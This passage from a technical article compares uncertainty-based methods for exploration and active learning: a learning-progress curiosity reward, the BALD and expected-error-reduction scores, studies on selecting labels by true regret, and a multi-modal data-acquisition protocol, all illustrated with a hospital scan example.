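
$$r=\bar\varepsilon_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon_{\text{new}}.$$

If an update halves the error in predicting what lies behind a door, from 0.10 to 0.05, the reward is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. If the error on the static is 1 before and after the update, the reward is 0. An agent rewarded for the error itself would get 1 for the static and 0.05 for the door.

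A second network estimates the old error. Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing about its environment. They also show that the estimate has to be an average, because a reward based on comparison with a single earlier model could be negative even when the agent had learned something.

They tested the method in a three-room maze with 2,176 positions. With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, the agent reached 1,434 positions, more than with any other method. It also reached the most positions, 1,340, when choosing to stand still replaced its view with a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards visiting unfamiliar places reached the most, 1,276.

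A second test used MountainCar, in which the agent drives a car in a valley. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and returned random observations.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
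| Prediction error on features it can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage to noise, but three rivals in this table and the wider comparison explored more than 89% without noise. Ensemble disagreement, an epistemic score, came second with noise, six points behind, which is a small gap given how much results varied over five runs. Estimating the noise and subtracting it worked poorly in both versions. Learning progress earned the highest score in four of six tests on three Atari games, each run with and without noise.

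This reward doesn't require separating the two kinds of uncertainty because it measures what the agent has learned. But the agent can calculate it only after making the observation, whereas a hospital has to decide which labels to buy before seeing them.

### Two ways to value a label

The mutual information score, or BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), is the total entropy of the prediction minus its expected entropy given the model's parameters. It measures how much a label should reveal about those parameters.

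Expected error reduction values a label by how much it should improve the retrained model. If $R(\mathcal D)$ is the average loss on future cases of a model trained on $\mathcal D$, then

$$s_{\text{EER}}(x)=R(\mathcal D)-\mathbb E_{y}\big[R(\mathcal D\cup\{(x,y)\})\big].$$

To compare the scores, suppose the hospital sees three kinds of scan and learns the chance of malignancy separately for each. The first shows the borderline nodule. The second shows an uncommon kind of nodule that the hospital has seen four times, two of them malignant. The third comes from the unfamiliar machine, and every chance of malignancy from 0 to 1 is still equally plausible. The classifier predicts 0.5 for all three.

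The BALD score for the unfamiliar machine is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, the same as for the coin we know nothing about.

For expected error reduction, let the loss be the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The avoidable part of that loss is the variance of the plausible probabilities, which is $1/12$ for the unfamiliar machine. One label, whether malignant or benign, reduces it to $1/18$. This improvement of $1/36$, or about 0.028, applies only to scans from that machine. If these make up 1% of future scans, the average loss falls by about 0.00028.

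| | Borderline nodule | Uncommon nodule | Unfamiliar machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible probabilities | Dir(50,50) | Dir(3,3) | Dir(1,1) |
| Entropy of the prediction (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BALD score (bits) | 0.007 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Fall in loss on this kind of scan | 0.00002 | 0.0051 | 0.028 |
| Share of future scans | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| Expected error reduction | 0.00001 | 0.00051 | 0.00028 |

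Entropy can't distinguish the three. BALD ranks the unfamiliar machine first, but a label for the uncommon nodule would improve the hospital's overall results more, because the hospital will see ten times as many such cases. Neither score ranks the borderline nodule first, even though it accounts for 40% of future scans. In this example, the standard argument correctly identifies what to avoid, but it isn't enough to decide which data to collect.

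Paplhám and colleagues explain that each score is optimal for its own goal when the developer buys a single label. Expected error reduction is usually impractical for a neural network. With 10,000 candidate scans and two possible diagnoses, the hospital would have to retrain the classifier 20,000 times before buying one label. The method also requires the true probabilities, but developers use the model's estimates instead.

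BALD takes much less computation, but its scores don't account for overlap between labels bought together. Labeling one scan from the unfamiliar machine lowers the score of the next such scan from 0.28 to 0.20 bits. A hospital that bought labels for the 500 highest-scoring scans at once might pay for many that give the same information.

BALD and expected error reduction are both related to regret, but neither generally equals it. BALD is the log-loss regret that a Bayesian model expects, and the true regret can be much higher, for example when every plausible model is confident and wrong. Expected error reduction depends on how a label changes regret across all future cases.

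In the one-dimensional regression problem described earlier, Paplhám and colleagues selected the top 20% of inputs under each of these three scores. For any two scores, at most 35% of the inputs selected under either were selected under both.

### Choosing by the true error

Two 2026 studies tested what would happen if a system knew its true epistemic error. Both measured this error as the regret under log loss, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, for true probabilities $p$ and prediction $q$, but they got very different results.

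Khorasani and colleagues used their generative models to produce small synthetic ImageNet pictures with known class probabilities. With the same number of labels, choosing the pictures with the highest true epistemic error improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing those with the highest entropy. It also needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same mid-range performance and beat random selection. The ratio doesn't show how large either improvement was, since gains of 1.6 and 1 percentage points would give the same ratio as gains of 16 and 10.

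Paplhám and colleagues ran their test on seven of the DCIC image collections, again taking each label's share of the annotations as its true probability. A network usually started with 500 labelled images and received 500 more in each of eight rounds. In one version, each added image came with only its most common label, and in the other it came with every label's share of the annotations.

With one label per image, choosing by true regret gave lower average accuracy than random selection in every repeat on six of the seven collections. With the annotators' shares, it stayed within 3% of random selection on all seven. Ordinary scores calculated from the same network, such as entropy, beat true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. The table shows the four collections on which the researchers also tested ordinary scores with one label per image. The averages are over the eight rounds.

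| | MiceBone | Pig | Plankton | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average | 77.1% | 51.0% | 87.2% | 81.7% |
| True regret, average | 77.5% | 47.7% | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| Best ordinary score, average | 79.1% | 51.3% | 88.7% | 84.3% |
| Random, after the last round | 78.0% | 51.9% | 87.5% | 82.9% |
| True regret, after the last round | 80.4% | 52.3% | 89.9% | 85.5% |

By the last round, true regret had overtaken random selection on all four, and on five of the seven collections, so its low averages come largely from a slow start. Khorasani and colleagues saw a similar pattern on their pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. Choosing by true epistemic error reduced accuracy at first, but accuracy later recovered, and all the methods ended at about 97% to 98%. True error can therefore look better in a comparison partway through or at the end than in an average over every round.

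### What could explain the difference

The first difference is the amount of noise. Even an ideal classifier would be wrong on 4% of the synthetic ImageNet pictures, so most of them clearly belong to one class. For such a picture, the true epistemic error is simply

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-\ln q(\text{true class}).$$

If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 1%, the error is 4.6 nats, even if it is almost certain of another class and its entropy is close to zero. Choosing by true error finds these confident mistakes, which entropy misses. With so little noise, this advantage probably comes mainly from using the correct labels, which no practical score can use before they are collected. Khorasani and colleagues instead attribute the advantage to avoiding noise.

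Annotators disagree much more about the DCIC images, where the same formula can select unhelpful ones. For example, annotators might be evenly split between two classes on one image, while the classifier is 99% sure of one class. On another image, all the annotators might agree while the classifier is undecided.

| | Annotators split, classifier sure | Annotators agree, classifier undecided |
|---|---|---|
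| True probabilities | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Prediction | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| True regret (nats) | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Entropy of the prediction (bits) | 0.08 | 1 |

A system that chooses by true regret requests a label for the first image. A single label can't show that the image is ambiguous, and may make the classifier even more confident. A system that uses entropy instead picks the second image, where one label is enough to show the right answer.

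This would explain why true regret did worse with single labels. When the network was trained on one label per image, true regret's average accuracy was typically 3.9% below that of random selection, but the two were about equal when it was trained on the annotators' shares. The results on the APPA-REAL face photographs fit the same explanation. The single label for each photograph was the median of people's age guesses, which is the best possible answer under the absolute-error loss used in the test. With this label, choosing by true regret reduced the error by 7.5% compared with random selection for a typical method, and by 2.8% when the networks were trained on all the guesses.

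However, misleading labels can't be the only explanation. Even when the network was given the annotators' shares, ordinary scores beat true regret in 43 of 45 comparisons on the DCIC images. Paplhám and colleagues point out that regret measures the error on one image, not how its label would affect predictions on the others. A photograph that resembles no other may have a very high regret, but correcting the error on it would hardly change any other prediction. This is why the uncommon nodule in the hospital example was a better choice than a scan from the unfamiliar machine.

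That explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody calculated the expected error reduction for these networks. It also doesn't explain why the same measure of error on single images worked well on the synthetic ImageNet pictures. The use of synthetic images doesn't explain that result on its own, since true regret did worse than random selection in every repeat on the artificial collection in DCIC.

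The studies also differ in their images, networks, starting data and measures of success. To find out how much noise matters, researchers would have to vary it while holding the rest fixed. The generative models of Khorasani and colleagues would suit this well because they provide the true probabilities.

The standard argument held up well in one respect: data uncertainty was a poor guide to which data to collect. Paplhám and colleagues also tested choosing the images with the highest true data uncertainty. With one label per image, this was worse than both random selection and true regret on all seven DCIC collections. On Plankton, average accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 87.2% for random selection. On the faces, with networks trained on all the guesses, it was also worse than random selection for all fourteen methods.

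The benefit is harder to obtain with estimated scores. On CIFAR-10, choosing images by a method's epistemic score under log loss, rather than by its total uncertainty, gave higher average accuracy for four methods, lower accuracy for seven and the same for two. CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous images, so there is little noise to avoid. A developer could check more directly whether a rule selects noisy images by having several people label a sample of its selections. If they often disagree, the labelling budget may be going to noise.

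### Labels or features

More labels can't resolve the borderline nodule, but another measurement might. Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition*, combine the two kinds of purchase in one protocol. "Modalities" are different sources of information about the same case, such as a patient's record, blood tests and microbiological cultures. The system starts with the cheapest and proceeds as follows:

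1. It lists the diagnoses that remain credible, using a method called conformal prediction. Developers calibrate the list on separate cases so that it contains the true diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 90%.
2. If the list has only one diagnosis, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it rejects the prediction and compares its epistemic and aleatoric scores.
3. If the epistemic score is at least as high, it buys labels for similar cases and retrains. If the aleatoric score is higher, it measures the next modality for this patient.
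4. It repeats these steps until one diagnosis remains or it has used every modality.

Data (aleatoric) uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the features in use, so adding a feature may reduce it. The protocol of Hoarau and colleagues therefore treats a high aleatoric score as a reason to look for such a feature, whereas the standard argument treats it only as a reason not to collect more labels.

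The comparison in step 3 can still choose the wrong purchase. The table applies it to four cases from earlier, using the entropy formula.

| Case | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | The system buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline nodule | 0.99 | 0.007 | Another measurement |
| Half the models give 0.9, half give 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Labels |
| Unfamiliar machine, nothing known | 0.72 | 0.28 | Another measurement |
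| Rare nodule, malignant four times out of four | 0.55 | 0.10 | Another measurement |

The first two choices are sensible. In the third, the system has no information about the machine, yet it would not buy labels because the formula counts most of the resulting uncertainty as noise. Another measurement may be right for this patient, but if the hospital expects hundreds more scans from that machine, labels could be much cheaper overall. Hoarau and colleagues call it a reasonable default to treat the two scores as comparable and equally important. A hospital that knows what measurements and labels cost could instead compare how much each purchase would reduce its losses.

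The protocol also requires the hospital to have unlabelled cases similar to the one it rejected. If the archive holds only scans from the old machines, the hospital would first have to get scans from the new clinic.

The 90% rate in step 1 is the share of lists that include the true diagnosis, and the share of the system's answers that are right can be lower. Suppose half of the lists contain both possible diagnoses, so they always include the true one. If the other half contain a single diagnosis that is right 80% of the time, the lists include the true diagnosis in 90% of cases, but one in five answers is wrong. The rate also applies only to cases from the same source as the calibration data, so it isn't guaranteed for scans from the new machine.

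Measuring another modality can also create a need for labels. To use a second scan taken three months later, the classifier has to learn from earlier patients who had both scans and whose outcome is known. If the archive has only a few dozen such patients, the second scan may remove most of the data uncertainty, but the classifier's predictions may stay uncertain because it has too few examples to learn how that scan relates to the outcome.
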